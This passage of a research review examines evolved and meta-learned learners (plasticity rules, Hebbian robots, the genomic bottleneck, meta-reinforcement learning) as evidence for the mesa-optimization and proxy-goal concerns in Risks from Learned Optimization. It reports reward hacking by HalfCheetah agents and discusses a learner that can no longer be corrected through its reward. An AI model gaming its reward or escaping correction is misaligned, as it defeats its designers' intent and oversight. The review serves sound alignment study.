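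Their agents built larger populations than agents whose behaviour an evolutionary algorithm had optimized directly. When the two kinds shared a world, the evolved families soon died out. The experiment compared ways of finding good behaviour and included no agents with evolved proxy rewards, so it doesn't show whether a learner rewarded for spreading its genes would outcompete one rewarded for food and company.

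### Populations without any reward

Agents can also evolve without an explicit reward. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes a simulation at Harvard's Kempner Institute with tens of thousands of agents, whose neural networks change only through mutation, with no learning signal. Where food and water were far apart, agents with a sense of direction evolved the ability to travel between them. This happened reliably in large worlds, but in small ones useful behaviour was often lost by chance. This is another reason for caution about Kanagawa and Doya's findings, which came from two dozen predators.

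In *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of non-episodic neuroevolution in large multi-agent environments* (2023), Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier gave thousands of agents recurrent networks, whose memory could let them adapt during their lives without changing their weights. Agents reproduced if they kept their energy high enough for long enough. Food grew back faster near other food, so overeating damaged the supply. Three of five runs collapsed. In one of the remaining two, some agents travelled widely and ate whatever they found, while others stayed near patches of food and ate sparingly. In the other, almost all were travellers.

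To find out what the agents had evolved to do, Hamon and colleagues tested 50 of them from the first run, each alone in small worlds with 10, 20 or 60 food items. Nine agents ate more greedily when food was scarce and held back when it was plentiful. This bears on the first premise of the evolution analogy, that selection produces learners, because nobody had programmed a learning rule or a reward into these agents. But Hamon and colleagues did not test whether the agents needed their memory to adjust how they ate. A fixed response to the amount of food in view could produce the same pattern.

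Also unlike in the original world, no food grew back in the test worlds. Sparing food was useful where the agents had evolved, but here it could not increase the later supply. The nine agents spared it anyway, which resembles a small goal failure. But Hamon and colleagues did not measure whether this shortened the agents' lives. Without a written reward, we also cannot tell whether the agents were trying to preserve their food supply or had only inherited a habit of leaving some food uneaten.

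## Evolved and meta-learned rules for changing synapses

Hamon and colleagues built no learning rule into their foragers, but other experimenters supply the general form of one and let the outer loop set the details. These are plasticity rules, which determine how the strength of a connection in a neural network changes with experience. (In animals, these connections are the synapses between nerve cells.) By adjusting the rule, the outer loop can shape how an agent learns without giving the agent any reward function.

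### One update of one connection

The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a connection grows stronger when the two neurons it joins are active together. Many of the experiments use a more general version of his rule:

$$\Delta w_{ij}=\eta\,(A\,o_i o_j+B\,o_i+C\,o_j+D).$$

Here $o_i$ is the activity of the sending neuron, $o_j$ is the activity of the receiving neuron and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The outer loop chooses $\eta$ and the four coefficients. Suppose it has settled on $\eta=0.1$, $A=1$, $B=-0.5$, $C=0$ and $D=0.1$, and the two neurons have activities of 0.5 and 0.8. Then

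$$\Delta w_{ij}=0.1\,(0.40-0.25+0+0.10)=0.025,$$

so a connection with a strength of 0.300 grows to 0.325. The calculation uses only what is available at the connection itself and includes nothing about how well the agent is doing.

Neuromodulation adds a signal that controls how much a connection changes, as dopamine does in animals. In *Evolutionary Advantages of Neuromodulated Plasticity in Dynamic, Reward-based Scenarios* (Soltoggio, Bullinaria and colleagues, 2008), some neurons send only modulatory signals, so the network's own activity determines when and where it learns. When a neuron receives a total modulatory input of $m_j$, its incoming connections change by the amount above multiplied by $\tanh(m_j/2)$. The example connection stays the same if $m_j=0$, gains 0.019 if $m_j=2$, and loses 0.019 if $m_j=-2$.

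### Evolution rediscovers a textbook rule

In *The Evolution of Learning*, Chalmers (1990) started with networks that could not learn and used simulated evolution to search for a rule that would make them learn. Each network had a single layer of connections and had to sort patterns of two to seven binary inputs into two classes. After each example it received the correct answer. The change in a connection could depend on its current strength, the input, the output, the correct answer and the products of any two of these. A genome of 35 bits encoded a coefficient for each of these ten terms and an overall scale. All networks started with random connection strengths and went through the examples ten times. The rule's fitness was their average accuracy afterwards on 20 tasks, where guessing would score 50%.

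Chalmers evolved 40 rules for 1,000 generations and repeated this ten times. The best rules scored between 79% and 98%, with an average of 92.3%. Two of the ten runs found the delta rule, which researchers already knew as a good way to train such networks:

$$\Delta w_{ij}=\eta\,o_i\,(t_j-o_j).$$

Two other runs produced close variants of the delta rule. Chalmers admits it was no coincidence that his genome could express this rule, but selection still had to find it among about 34 billion possible genomes.

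The delta rule has an identifiable objective, because for the kind of output unit Chalmers used, each update is a step of gradient descent on a standard measure of prediction error. Evolution had therefore produced learners that reduce their error, although no gene explicitly encodes that goal. This objective differs from fitness only in form, since fitness measured accuracy at the end of life while the rule corrects one example at a time.

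Rules that evolved on more tasks were better at learning new ones. Chalmers tested the rules from the 20-task runs on ten new tasks, where they scored 91.9%, almost as high as on the tasks they had evolved on. Rules that had evolved on a single task scored 89.7% on that task and 53% on new ones. The gap between scores on old and new tasks nearly closed when evolution used about ten tasks. This is good evidence for what *Risks from Learned Optimization* predicts about varied and uniform environments, at least for simple tasks with a teacher.

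Every network started with random weights and had to change them to do anything useful, even when its rule had evolved on a single task. Chalmers regards these single-task rules as programs for developing an innate ability. Evolution could not store the solution in the weights, so it stored it in the rule for changing them. A network whose weights change with experience may therefore only be developing a behaviour that its rule already specifies. On new tasks, the networks with single-task rules seem to have lacked competence, although an average near 50% could also hide some tasks that they reliably got wrong.

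In *Learning a synaptic learning rule*, Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier (1991) also treated the rule as a function with adjustable parameters, shared by many neurons, and considered setting them by gradient descent or genetic algorithms. Their later paper, *On the Search for New Learning Rules for ANNs* (1995), analyzes mathematically how well a rule fitted to one set of tasks works on another, which Chalmers had measured. Chalmers and Bengio's group both fixed the form of the rule in advance in this work. Chalmers also suggested evolving the formula itself as a small program, and Bengio and colleagues tried such a search in 1994.

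### Robots that begin with random connections

Unlike Chalmers's networks, which received the correct answer after every example, the robots in Floreano and Urzelai's *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness* (2000) received neither answers nor rewards. A small wheeled robot had to drive over a black area to switch on a lamp at the other end of an arena, then go to the lamp and stay there. Its fitness was the share of its 50-second life that it spent under the lit lamp. The robot could sense walls and light, but not the colour of the floor.

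The robot's network had 12 neurons and 144 connections, which started at random strengths. For each neuron, the genome specified a learning rate and one of four Hebbian rules for all its incoming connections. Robots with these plastic connections reached a fitness of about 0.6. Robots with inherited, fixed weights took more than 100 generations to reach about 0.5, which the plastic robots passed after about 40. Adding random noise to fixed weights lowered fitness to between 0.1 and 0.2, so changing weights alone does not explain the plastic robots' advantage.

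Floreano and Urzelai then added a gene for each neuron that determined whether its incoming connections were plastic or fixed. The proportion of plastic neurons in the best robots rose over the generations. This supports the idea that selection favours adaptive agents even in a world that hardly varies. But a plastic neuron needed only five bits of genome, while a fixed one needed 60, five for each of its 12 incoming connections. Plasticity may therefore have spread because good plastic neurons were easier to find. Hinton and Nowlan's learners had a similar advantage.

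Floreano and Urzelai tested the evolved networks in new conditions by moving them to a larger robot with six wheels and different sensors. Over ten tests, one plastic network averaged 0.32 and one fixed network 0.07. On the small robot, the example plastic network had averaged 0.50 and the example fixed network 0.30. The researchers write that the move did not affect the plastic networks, but the plastic score was lower on the larger robot. The size of any loss is uncertain because the scores may belong to different individuals and the arenas differed. The fixed networks clearly lost more. In a related paper, *Evolutionary Robotics*, Urzelai and Floreano report that plastic networks also adapted to strong changes in the environment without further evolution.

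Floreano and Urzelai prefer to call this "self-organization" rather than "learning", because they had no evidence that the robots acquired new skills or stored knowledge. The distinction matters for the first premise of the evolution analogy, because a network that only assembles a standard behaviour from random parts is at best a learner in a weak sense.

Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, used the general Hebbian rule in much larger networks and evolved separate coefficients for every connection. One of their agents was a simulated four-legged robot with 12,288 connections and therefore 61,440 coefficients. (Later researchers evolved far fewer rules than connections.) Fitness was the distance the robot walked along a fixed axis in 1,000 steps, but the network never received this number. During evolution, half the test walks used an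 intact body and half a body with a damaged right front leg. Afterwards, the researchers damaged the left front leg instead:

| Body | Distance with Hebbian rules | Distance with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1,051 | 1,604 |
| Right front leg damaged | 1,019 | 1,431 |
| Left front leg damaged (new) | 452 | 68 |

The fixed networks did better on the bodies they had evolved on but failed on the new one. The figures come from the best robots of a single evolutionary run, and not all the evolved rules worked for the new injury. Najarro and Risi suspect that rules would have to evolve on many injuries to adapt reliably, which fits Chalmers's finding about the number of tasks.

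Najarro and Risi's robots needed only 30 to 80 steps to get from random weights to a good gait. When they set a third of the weights to zero mid-walk, the network recovered within about ten steps. They describe the good weights as an attractor, a state to which the rules repeatedly return the network.

This recovery does not show that the robot has a goal, since a ball also rolls back to the bottom of a bowl without having one. With five evolved numbers per connection, the rules may store much of the gait, as Chalmers's single-task rules stored a solution. The robot's response to the new injury is better evidence of a goal, because the robot had to move differently to make progress in the same direction. But the rules may simply produce a gait that tolerates damage.

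A racing-car simulation gave a similar result. The network had to use camera images to drive on randomly generated tracks, and it started every race with new random weights in its plastic layers. The best Hebbian network scored 872 points on average, compared with 711 for the best network with fixed weights.

### Reward as an ordinary input

Some agents can sense reward without having a built-in drive to increase it. In Soltoggio and colleagues' mazes, an agent travels down a corridor, turns left or right, collects whatever is at the end and returns home. One end holds a reward of 1.0 and the others 0.2. The large reward moves after about 50 trips, so an agent needs to find it, remember the route and later abandon that route. The amount of reward enters the network as a sensory input, like the signals for junctions and for home, and any use the network makes of it has to evolve.

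Soltoggio and colleagues evolved fixed, plastic and neuromodulated networks, 50 times each. Plastic networks did far better than fixed ones. Neuromodulation helped only slightly in a maze with two ends, but considerably in one with four, where modulated networks came close to the highest possible score. Evolution then continued for a thousand generations in which mutations could remove neurons but not add them. Modulatory neurons disappeared if the experimenters had disabled their effect on learning, but about two per network remained if the effect was intact.

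With modulation switched off, finished agents still travelled along corridors and turned at junctions without crashing more often. But most could turn in only one direction, and none could learn where the large reward was.

One published network, which solves the larger maze, has $A=B=D=0$, $C=-0.38$ and $\eta=-94.6$. Its rule therefore reduces to

$$\Delta w_{ij}=35.9\,\tanh(m_j/2)\,o_j.$$

This formula has no term for reward. The agent's interest in reward depends on how the inputs and modulatory neurons are wired, so printing the learning rule would not reveal it. In the experiments with evolved reward functions, the experimenter could at least print the inner objective, though it was easy to misread.

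Gradient descent can also design plastic networks. Miconi, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Differentiable plasticity*, gave each connection a fixed part and a part that changes by a Hebbian rule, so that its total strength is

$$w_{ij}+\alpha_{ij}H_{ij}(t).$$

$H_{ij}$ builds up during the lifetime, while the outer loop sets the weight $w_{ij}$ and the degree of plasticity $\alpha_{ij}$. Networks with over two million parameters learned to memorize and reconstruct photographs they had never seen before, which ordinary recurrent networks failed to do. Plastic networks also explored a maze better than non-plastic ones. *Backpropamine* (2020) added neuromodulation to this method. These results show that plastic learners do not need an evolutionary outer loop.

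*AutoHebb* (2026) trains plasticity coefficients and a neuromodulator with gradients that pass through the whole inner loop. *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers* (2025) adds plasticity rules to transformers, the type of network used for most language models. These rules depend only on the network's activity or on a target that the network generates itself. A self-generated target comes closer to an inner objective than a bare Hebbian rule, because learning moves the network towards something it has produced. Nolfi and Parisi evolved self-teaching agents on the same principle in the 1990s.

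### A population that stops learning from reward

These experimenters decided in advance whether their agents would learn from reward. In *Breaching the Bottleneck*, Arnold, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) let this evolve and followed a population as it went from learning by reward to learning without it.

Arnold and colleagues observe that reward is easy to learn from but carries little information. An animal can repeat whatever was followed by reward without understanding its task. To learn from anything else, it needs built-in assumptions about the task. Rats, for example, readily link sickness to a flavour they tasted much earlier, but not to lights or sounds that accompanied the flavour. Arnold and colleagues suggest that such specialized learning is too hard to evolve from scratch, so evolution begins with learning from reward and gradually replaces it with faster methods.

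In their simulation, an agent starts at the centre of a plane and a target appears at a distance of 1 in a random direction. The agent has ten steps to get as close as it can. It then receives a reward of $1-d$, where $d$ is the remaining distance, so standing still earns zero. The task is difficult because the agent sees the target in a rotated view. The rotation stays the same throughout a lifetime of 50 trials but differs between lifetimes.

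The agent could work out the rotation without any reward. If $R$ is the rotation, $g$ the target's position and $p_t$ the agent's position, the agent sees $y_t=R(g-p_t)$. After a move $v_t$, its view changes by

$$y_{t+1}-y_t=-R\,v_t.$$

The agent knows its own move and sees the target before and after it, so a single step is in principle enough to determine $R$. The network receives all three as inputs, so a large enough network could calculate the right direction afresh at each step after the first without changing its weights.

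Each agent had two ways of changing its connections. One was A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The other was neuromodulation, in which activity in one part of the network generates target strengths $\hat w$ for connections elsewhere:

$$\Delta w=\eta\,\beta\odot(\hat w-w).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each connection has its own rate in $\beta$, while all connections share the rate $\eta$, which can stop learning once it is complete. Arnold and colleagues made the reward available only to A2C, and not to the neuromodulation, to make the two easier to tell apart.

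They evolved 100 agents for 1,500 generations and tested each agent on 64 rotations per generation. To find out what each mechanism contributed, they repeatedly tested the best agent with one of the two turned off. In the run they analysed most closely, the change had four phases:

1. Around generation 3, a mutation switched on reinforcement learning, whose rate had started at zero.
2. Around generation 5, neuromodulation began to help but achieved little on its own.
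3. From about generation 10, agents could learn with reinforcement learning turned off, and neuromodulation took over more and more of the work.
4. From about generation 100, fitness levelled off and reinforcement learning made hardly any difference. By the end it no longer changed the weights at all.

All five runs followed a similar course. Arnold and colleagues compare it to the Baldwin effect, except that the agents came to inherit a fast way of learning the behaviour rather than the behaviour itself.

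| Agent | Performance |
|---|---|
| A2C without evolution | Needs over 3,000 trials to do well |
| Evolved with A2C only | About 0.7 after 50 trials |
| Evolved with A2C and restricted neuromodulation | About 0.75 after 50 trials |
| Evolved with A2C and full neuromodulation | Over 0.9 after 5 trials |

In the third row, neuromodulation could use only a single number, the network's own estimate of future reward. The benefit was small, which suggests that the richer information accounted for most of the improvement. Agents from early generations set off in random directions, while those from late generations began every first trial with nearly the same movement and then curved towards the target, as if using the first steps to test how their view was rotated.

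Arnold and colleagues emphasize that the final agent learns more than 300 times as fast as A2C. But the population needed 480 million trials to evolve this ability, and it works only on tasks of this kind. Arnold and colleagues accept that the comparison may seem unfair, and present it as a measure of how much speed a learning algorithm loses by being general.

The role of natural selection is also less clear than the four phases suggest. Half the mutations to ordinary connections moved the inherited weights towards those the parent had learned. Half the mutations to neuromodulation ran an optimizer that trained the neuromodulation to reproduce the parent's learned behaviour as quickly as possible, without reward. The program converted reward-based learning into reward-free learning by design, and selection kept the results that worked. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that these mutations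 are biologically implausible and plan to try random ones. When they evolved agents with neuromodulation alone, fitness stayed near zero. This fits their theory that reward must come first, but fitness may also have stayed low because the special mutations had no useful learning to copy.

### What such learners do outside their tasks

Arnold and colleagues' final agent learns, but it is hard to say whether it has an objective of its own, as the first premise requires. It has no reward function, and reinforcement learning no longer affects it. It may also lack the internal search that Hubinger and colleagues require of a mesa-optimizer. Its neuromodulation changes its connection strengths in response to what it sees, which lets it reach the target. Selection can evidently produce a capable learner without an explicit objective that anyone could find.

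However, an agent can cause harm in new conditions without a written objective. Suppose the target became dangerous and the reward changed to $d-1$. The final agent would still find out how its view was turned, reach the target and score below −0.9, while an agent that stood still would score zero. By Shah and colleagues' behavioural definition, this would be a goal failure. The agent could not correct it, because the reward can no longer influence what it does. An agent with working reinforcement learning could eventually learn to avoid the target, although it might need thousands of trials.

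Arnold and colleagues see independence from reward as a possible advantage, since a learner built to maximize an external reward "is controlled by that environment". But this independence also prevents people from correcting the learner through its reward. Selection did not preserve this way of correcting it because the purpose of the task never changed during evolution.

A mirror-image view would test something different. The target would still be good to reach, but an agent adapted to rotations might misread how its movements change what it sees and wander off, which would be a competence failure. Arnold and colleagues got good results with a three-dimensional version of the task but did not test evolved agents on a mirrored view or a dangerous target.

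The same approach could help interpret the other agents. If the fitness of Najarro and Risi's robot depended on walking in the opposite direction, its Hebbian rules would have no information about the change. It would presumably keep walking the old way, even with a damaged leg. The maze agents are harder to predict because they can sense reward. They evolved with rewards of 1.0 and 0.2, so a network that repeats its route whenever the reward exceeds 0.5 would have done as well as one that looks for the largest reward. With rewards of 0.6 and 1.0, the first network would keep repeating the route to 0.6 if it found that first, while the second would keep exploring.

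## Compressing a network into a small genome

Najarro and Risi's walking robot inherited five numbers for each of its 12,288 connections. A human genome has no room for anything like this, as Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, shows with a rough calculation. The brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Naming the target of one connection takes $\log_2 10^{11}\approx 37$ bits, so a full list would take about $3.7\times10^{15}$ bits. The genome has about $3\times10^9$ letters of two bits each, which is roughly 600,000 times too few. (The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and its genome could list every connection.)

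The genome of a large animal therefore has to contain rules for wiring a brain, and Zador calls this compression the genomic bottleneck. The rules can still specify many innate responses to simple cues. For example, rats avoid the smell of fox urine, and mice react defensively to looming shapes. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the further example of newly hatched turtles, which head for the sea.

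*Risks from Learned Optimization* attributes human proxies partly to the limited space in the genome. If that is their main cause, the fourth premise of the evolution analogy is doubtful, because gradient descent sets every weight of an AI system directly.

But Zador thinks the bottleneck may select for more generic wiring and learning rules, which are more likely to work in new situations. He is writing about skills, but the same reasoning could apply to goals. A small genome might have room only for a liking for crude cues, such as red berries. Or it might leave out the special cases and encode a general rule, such as a liking for anything that raises the animal's energy.

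### Generating a large network from a small one

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) built a working model of the bottleneck in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. A large network performs a task, and a much smaller one, the g-network, represents the genome. Every neuron in the large network has a binary label, which can be short because 20 digits are enough to distinguish a million neurons. For each connection, the g-network receives the labels of the two neurons and outputs the connection's strength.

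Shuvaev and colleagues want a genome $G$ that minimizes

$$J=E_0(G)+\gamma H(G).$$

$E_0$ is the large network's error before it has done any learning of its own, $H$ is the complexity of the genome, and $\gamma$ is the price of complexity. In practice, they chose the number of parameters in the g-network and then reduced the error as far as they could. For recognizing handwritten digits, they repeated these steps 500 times:

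1. Train the large network briefly, on 10,000 images.
2. Train the g-network to reproduce the large network's new weights.
3. Replace the large network's weights with those that the g-network generates.

Both networks learned by gradient descent. The large network's learning went straight back into the genome, which Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge is biologically unrealistic. Arnold and colleagues' mutations helped their agents in a similar way.

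On the image tasks, where guessing would score 10%, the generated networks performed well from the start:

| Task | Parameters in large network | Compression | Accuracy before learning | Accuracy when fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

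Compression went further in the video game BeamRider. A network with 3.3 million parameters played almost as well as a trained one after about 3,500-fold compression, which leaves fewer than 1,000 numbers in the genome. This is still far below the factor of 600,000 in Zador's calculation.

### What the compressed networks passed on

Compression gave the photograph network higher initial accuracy than a network with random weights, but did not make it learn faster. Once the random network had reached the same accuracy, the two improved at the same pace. This experiment could hardly have produced the generic learning rules that Zador has in mind, because the programmers supplied the learning rule and the g-network generated only the starting weights.

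The g-networks sometimes captured features that were useful for other tasks. Shuvaev and colleagues took the network for photographs and trained it to read house numbers. Starting from generated weights cut the training from about 20 passes through the data to one. Starting from the full set of trained weights did the same, but required transferring 92 times as many numbers. When they transferred only the first layer, which detects simple visual features, the network learned faster with the compressed version, reaching 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for the uncompressed layer.

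However, transferring the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights. A g-network trained on handwritten digits also slightly slowed learning to classify clothing. So compressing a network to a few thousand numbers doesn't guarantee a general solution, because those numbers can still encode something specific to the original task.

The result most relevant to goals comes from HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated animal earns reward for running fast and loses some for using force. Agents trained from random weights often moved in odd ways, such as tumbling on their heads or gliding on their backs. Shuvaev and colleagues call this reward hacking, which usually means earning reward in a way the designer did not intend. Agents that started from a network compressed 4.9-fold used only conventional gaits.

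When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, the compressed agents did badly at first but recovered within several hundred trials. Agents that started with the full trained weights recovered much more slowly, because they had to unlearn their odd gaits.

This supports the idea that compression favours general solutions, though only for ways of moving. An agent that glides on its back still moves forward at speed, which is what it was rewarded for. The compressed and uncompressed agents had the same reward function, and the experiment doesn't show that they pursued different goals.

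### Regular networks and shared learning rules

Researchers in neuroevolution, who use evolutionary algorithms to design neural networks, used compact genomes long before this. A direct encoding lists each connection separately in the genome, while an indirect encoding stores a short recipe for the network. HyperNEAT, an indirect encoding that Stanley, D'Ambrosio and Gauci described in 2009, gives every neuron a position in space. A small evolved network of mathematical functions takes the coordinates of two neurons and returns the strength of their connection. Its functions include symmetrical ones such as the bell curve, so it easily produces networks with symmetrical or repeated patterns.

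Tonelli and Mouret (2013), in *On the Relationships between Generative Encodings, Regularity, and Learning Abilities*, tested whether such regular networks are better at learning things that evolution did not select them to learn. Each agent had to learn which of four levers to press for each of four lights. Several lights can share a lever, so there are $4^4=256$ possible assignments of levers to lights. For each assignment, a network started with random values in its changeable connections and had 90 trials, each followed by a reward or punishment signal. Evolution selected networks by their scores on only a few assignments, and Tonelli and Mouret then tested the best ones on all 256.

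They compared a direct encoding, a simplified HyperNEAT, and a "map-based" encoding in which whole groups of neurons share the same genes. Directly encoded networks needed selection on six or more assignments to reach the level of general learning that map-based networks reached with two. HyperNEAT networks fell in between. All map-based networks had at least one symmetry, as did 80–100% of the HyperNEAT networks and 20–70% of the directly encoded ones. Even among directly encoded networks, the more symmetrical ones learned new assignments better, which suggests that regularity itself matters.

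However, the task suits regular networks because the four lights are interchangeable. If one light had always meant danger, a network that treated all lights alike would have been at a disadvantage.

Tonelli and Mouret's result also bears on which cues a learner follows. A network that evolves on one assignment can succeed with habits that suit only that assignment, but it must use the reward signal to succeed on all 256. In their experiments, the more compact encodings favoured learners that followed reward in a wider range of situations. However, the reward signal was always correct, and the agents had no easier cue to follow instead.

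Risi and Stanley's *Indirectly Encoding Neural Plasticity as a Pattern of Local Rules* (2010) applied indirect encoding to the rules by which connections change, so that evolution would not have to discover a separate rule for every connection. Pedersen and Risi's *Evolving and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules* (2021) instead started with one rule per connection, as in Najarro and Risi's robot, and repeatedly merged similar rules during evolution, reducing 12,288 rules to 384.

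Pedersen and Risi report that merging rules made the robot more robust. But on 30 bodies not used during evolution, its improvement over robots with unmerged rules was small compared with the spread of the scores. Fixed-weight networks trained with added noise did about as well. The genome also shrinks less than the number of rules suggests, because it still has to record which rule each connection uses. With 384 rules, that takes about 8.6 bits per connection, or roughly 105,000 bits in total.

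Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020) ran a more direct test in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, and it failed. They limited the number of rules from the start and let evolution choose the rules and assign them to connections at the same time. The robots barely moved, even with the standard body. After several changes to the search method, the best robot covered a distance of 555, compared with 928 for a robot with one rule per connection. Palm and colleagues attribute the poor results to a chicken-and-egg problem, since it is hard to improve a rule before it has connections, and hard to assign connections to rules that don't work yet.

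This failure is weak evidence about small genomes, because the method needed a separate number for every combination of connection and rule. With 96 shared rules, it needed about 1.2 million numbers, far more than the 61,440 in the original robot.

Two papers from 2026 add evidence about skills. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues trained networks on memory tasks, such as reporting whether the most recent bits in a sequence contain an odd number of ones. The networks grew by one module each time the task became longer. In some networks, a separate small network generated the links between modules from the labels of the neurons and the module.

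When a small genome generated the network's weights, the number of values to train stayed nearly constant as the task grew, whereas ordinary training needed more values for every new module. Networks with small modules also tolerated random changes to their weights better when the weights were generated this way. The generated links were similar across modules, with average correlations of 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 after ordinary training. Hamidi and colleagues suggest that such compression helps networks learn reusable patterns, but leave this for later work.

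*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that networks grown from a compact developmental genome had an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over randomly wired ones. The two groups also had different weight distributions, which may explain part of the advantage. It is also unclear whether growth matters or any indirect encoding would produce the same result, because there is no comparison with HyperNEAT or a similar method.

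### From compression to proxies

These experiments compress policies, wiring or learning rules and measure skill. None compresses a goal or a reward function and then measures which proxy survives. Palm and colleagues point out that their agents never observe reward during their lives, so all their training and test tasks must have the same reward function. These experiments therefore don't test whether a small genome leads to proxy goals.

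Shuvaev and colleagues' formula does help to show what the answer depends on. Suppose a genome could contain either a proxy $P$ or the outer objective $F$ as the agent's reward function. Let $E$ be the agent's shortfall in fitness with each, and $H$ the space each takes up in the genome. The proxy has the lower total cost if

$$E_P-E_F<\gamma\,(H_F-H_P).$$

In Batali and Grundy's small-world, the preference for even numbers depends on one fewer binary digit than the accurate standard and lowers fitness by roughly 0.03 compared with an idealized learner. This proxy therefore scores better under the formula whenever the penalty per digit is above roughly 0.03. Batali and Grundy found this proxy, but they compared worlds and agent designs, not genomes of different sizes, so we can't say that compression caused it.

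In the berry world, compression can favour either a specific cue or a general rule, depending on how many foods there are. If red berries are the only food, a liking for red takes little space and works well enough. If there are fifty foods of different colours and smells, a list of fifty likings takes up far more space than a single liking for rises in energy. Compression should then favour the general rule, provided the forager can sense its own energy. Compression could still rule out a liking for fitness itself, which no animal can sense directly.

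Selection can also favour a crude cue because nothing in the task penalizes it. *Evolving interpretable plasticity for spiking networks* describes an automated search for learning rules meant to detect patterns in the timing of neural signals. If the neurons that carried the pattern had also been more active on average than the others, the search could have found rules that detected only the difference in activity. The experimenters had to equalize average activity to exclude this shortcut.

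Removing the bottleneck would not be enough to prevent proxies. Even when $\gamma=0$, selection favours a proxy if the agent learns better from it, as with the thirst penalty in Hungry-Thirsty.

It is also uncertain how tightly the bottleneck constrains animals' goals. Zador's calculation concerns a list of $10^{14}$ connections, whereas the reward function of Kanagawa and Doya's prey consisted of four numbers. The human genome has room for a far longer reward function, and these studies did not measure how much of the genome would be needed to specify a brain that recognizes something as abstract as fitness. Genome size is also not fixed. The marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times as large as ours, which Zador takes as a sign that the human genome could have been much larger.

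## Reinforcement learning that produces a second learner

Gradient descent adjusts every weight of a network directly, so it does not have to pass a learner through a genomic bottleneck, but it can still produce a learner. In 2016, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (*RL²*) and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (*Learning to reinforcement learn*) trained recurrent networks by ordinary reinforcement learning on long series of related tasks. The trained networks could then learn a new task from experience while their weights stayed fixed. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning.

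The programmers gave this second learner no reward function or plasticity rule of its own, so these experiments can test the first premise of the evolution analogy, that an outer optimizer produces learners.

### Learning in activity instead of weights

At each step, the network receives its latest observation $x_t$ along with its own previous action and the reward that followed. With weights $\theta$ and memory activity $h_t$, it computes

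$$h_t=g_\theta(h_{t-1},x_t,a_{t-1},r_{t-1}),\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t).$$

Training repeats four steps:

1. The program picks a task at random and clears the network's memory.
2. The agent acts for one lifetime, during which $h_t$ changes with every input.
3. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts $\theta$ to increase the total reward per lifetime.
4. The next lifetime begins with a different task.

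After training, the experimenters freeze $\theta$ and present new tasks. The agent is not told which task it faces, and no fixed behaviour suits them all. To score well, it has to infer the task from its past rewards, and only $h_t$ can carry that information forward. In Duan and colleagues' version, a lifetime can include several attempts at the same task. The agent keeps its memory between attempts, so exploring in the first one can improve its score in later ones.

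A bandit, named after the slot machine, is the simplest such task. The agent repeatedly chooses among several arms, each with its own probability of paying out. In one of Wang and colleagues' versions, one arm pays 75% of the time and the other 25%, and the good arm changes at random between lifetimes. An ideal player needs to remember only one number, $k$. The player adds one to $k$ for each sign that arm 1 is the good arm (a payout from arm 1 or no payout from arm 2) and subtracts one for each sign that arm 2 is. The probability that arm 1 is good is then $3^k/(1+3^k)$, because each sign multiplies or divides the odds by three.

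| Pull | Arm | Payout | $k$ afterwards | Probability that arm 1 is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | No | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | No | −1 | 25% |
| 4 | 2 | Yes | −2 | 10% |
| 5 | 2 | Yes | −3 | 4% |

The player switches arms after the third pull without changing its weights. A network that plays this bandit well must keep something equivalent to $k$ in its activity. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs, its performance fell to chance.

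In another version, each arm has an independent probability of paying out. Wang and colleagues trained networks on 20,000 lifetimes of 100 pulls and then froze the weights. The best networks did better than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard bandit algorithms, but worse than the Gittins index, a method that is optimal for this kind of problem. Duan and colleagues ran a similar comparison with more arms:

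| Arms | Pulls | Random choice | Gittins index (approximate) | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The numbers are average total rewards. To find out why the network fell behind in the largest task, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins player's choices, and this network matched that player's performance. So the network could implement a better learner than the one the outer loop had produced.

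The second learner can work differently from the algorithm that trained it. Wang and colleagues used a task from neuroscience in which each of two choices usually leads to its own room, but one time in four leads to the other. Suppose the agent makes the first choice, happens to land in the second room and finds a reward there. An algorithm that only reinforces rewarded choices would favour the first choice again, but an agent that uses the layout would switch to the second, which is more likely to lead back to that room. The trained network switched, although the training algorithm had no model of the layout. Wang and colleagues caution that this pattern has other possible explanations.

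They also copied a classic experiment with monkeys, in which one of two unfamiliar objects always hides food. Their agent saw two new photographs in each lifetime, one worth +1 and the other −1. After the first choice, successful agents picked the right photograph every time, even if that choice had been wrong. But only 43% of training runs with the better network design reached this level, as did 26% with the simpler one.

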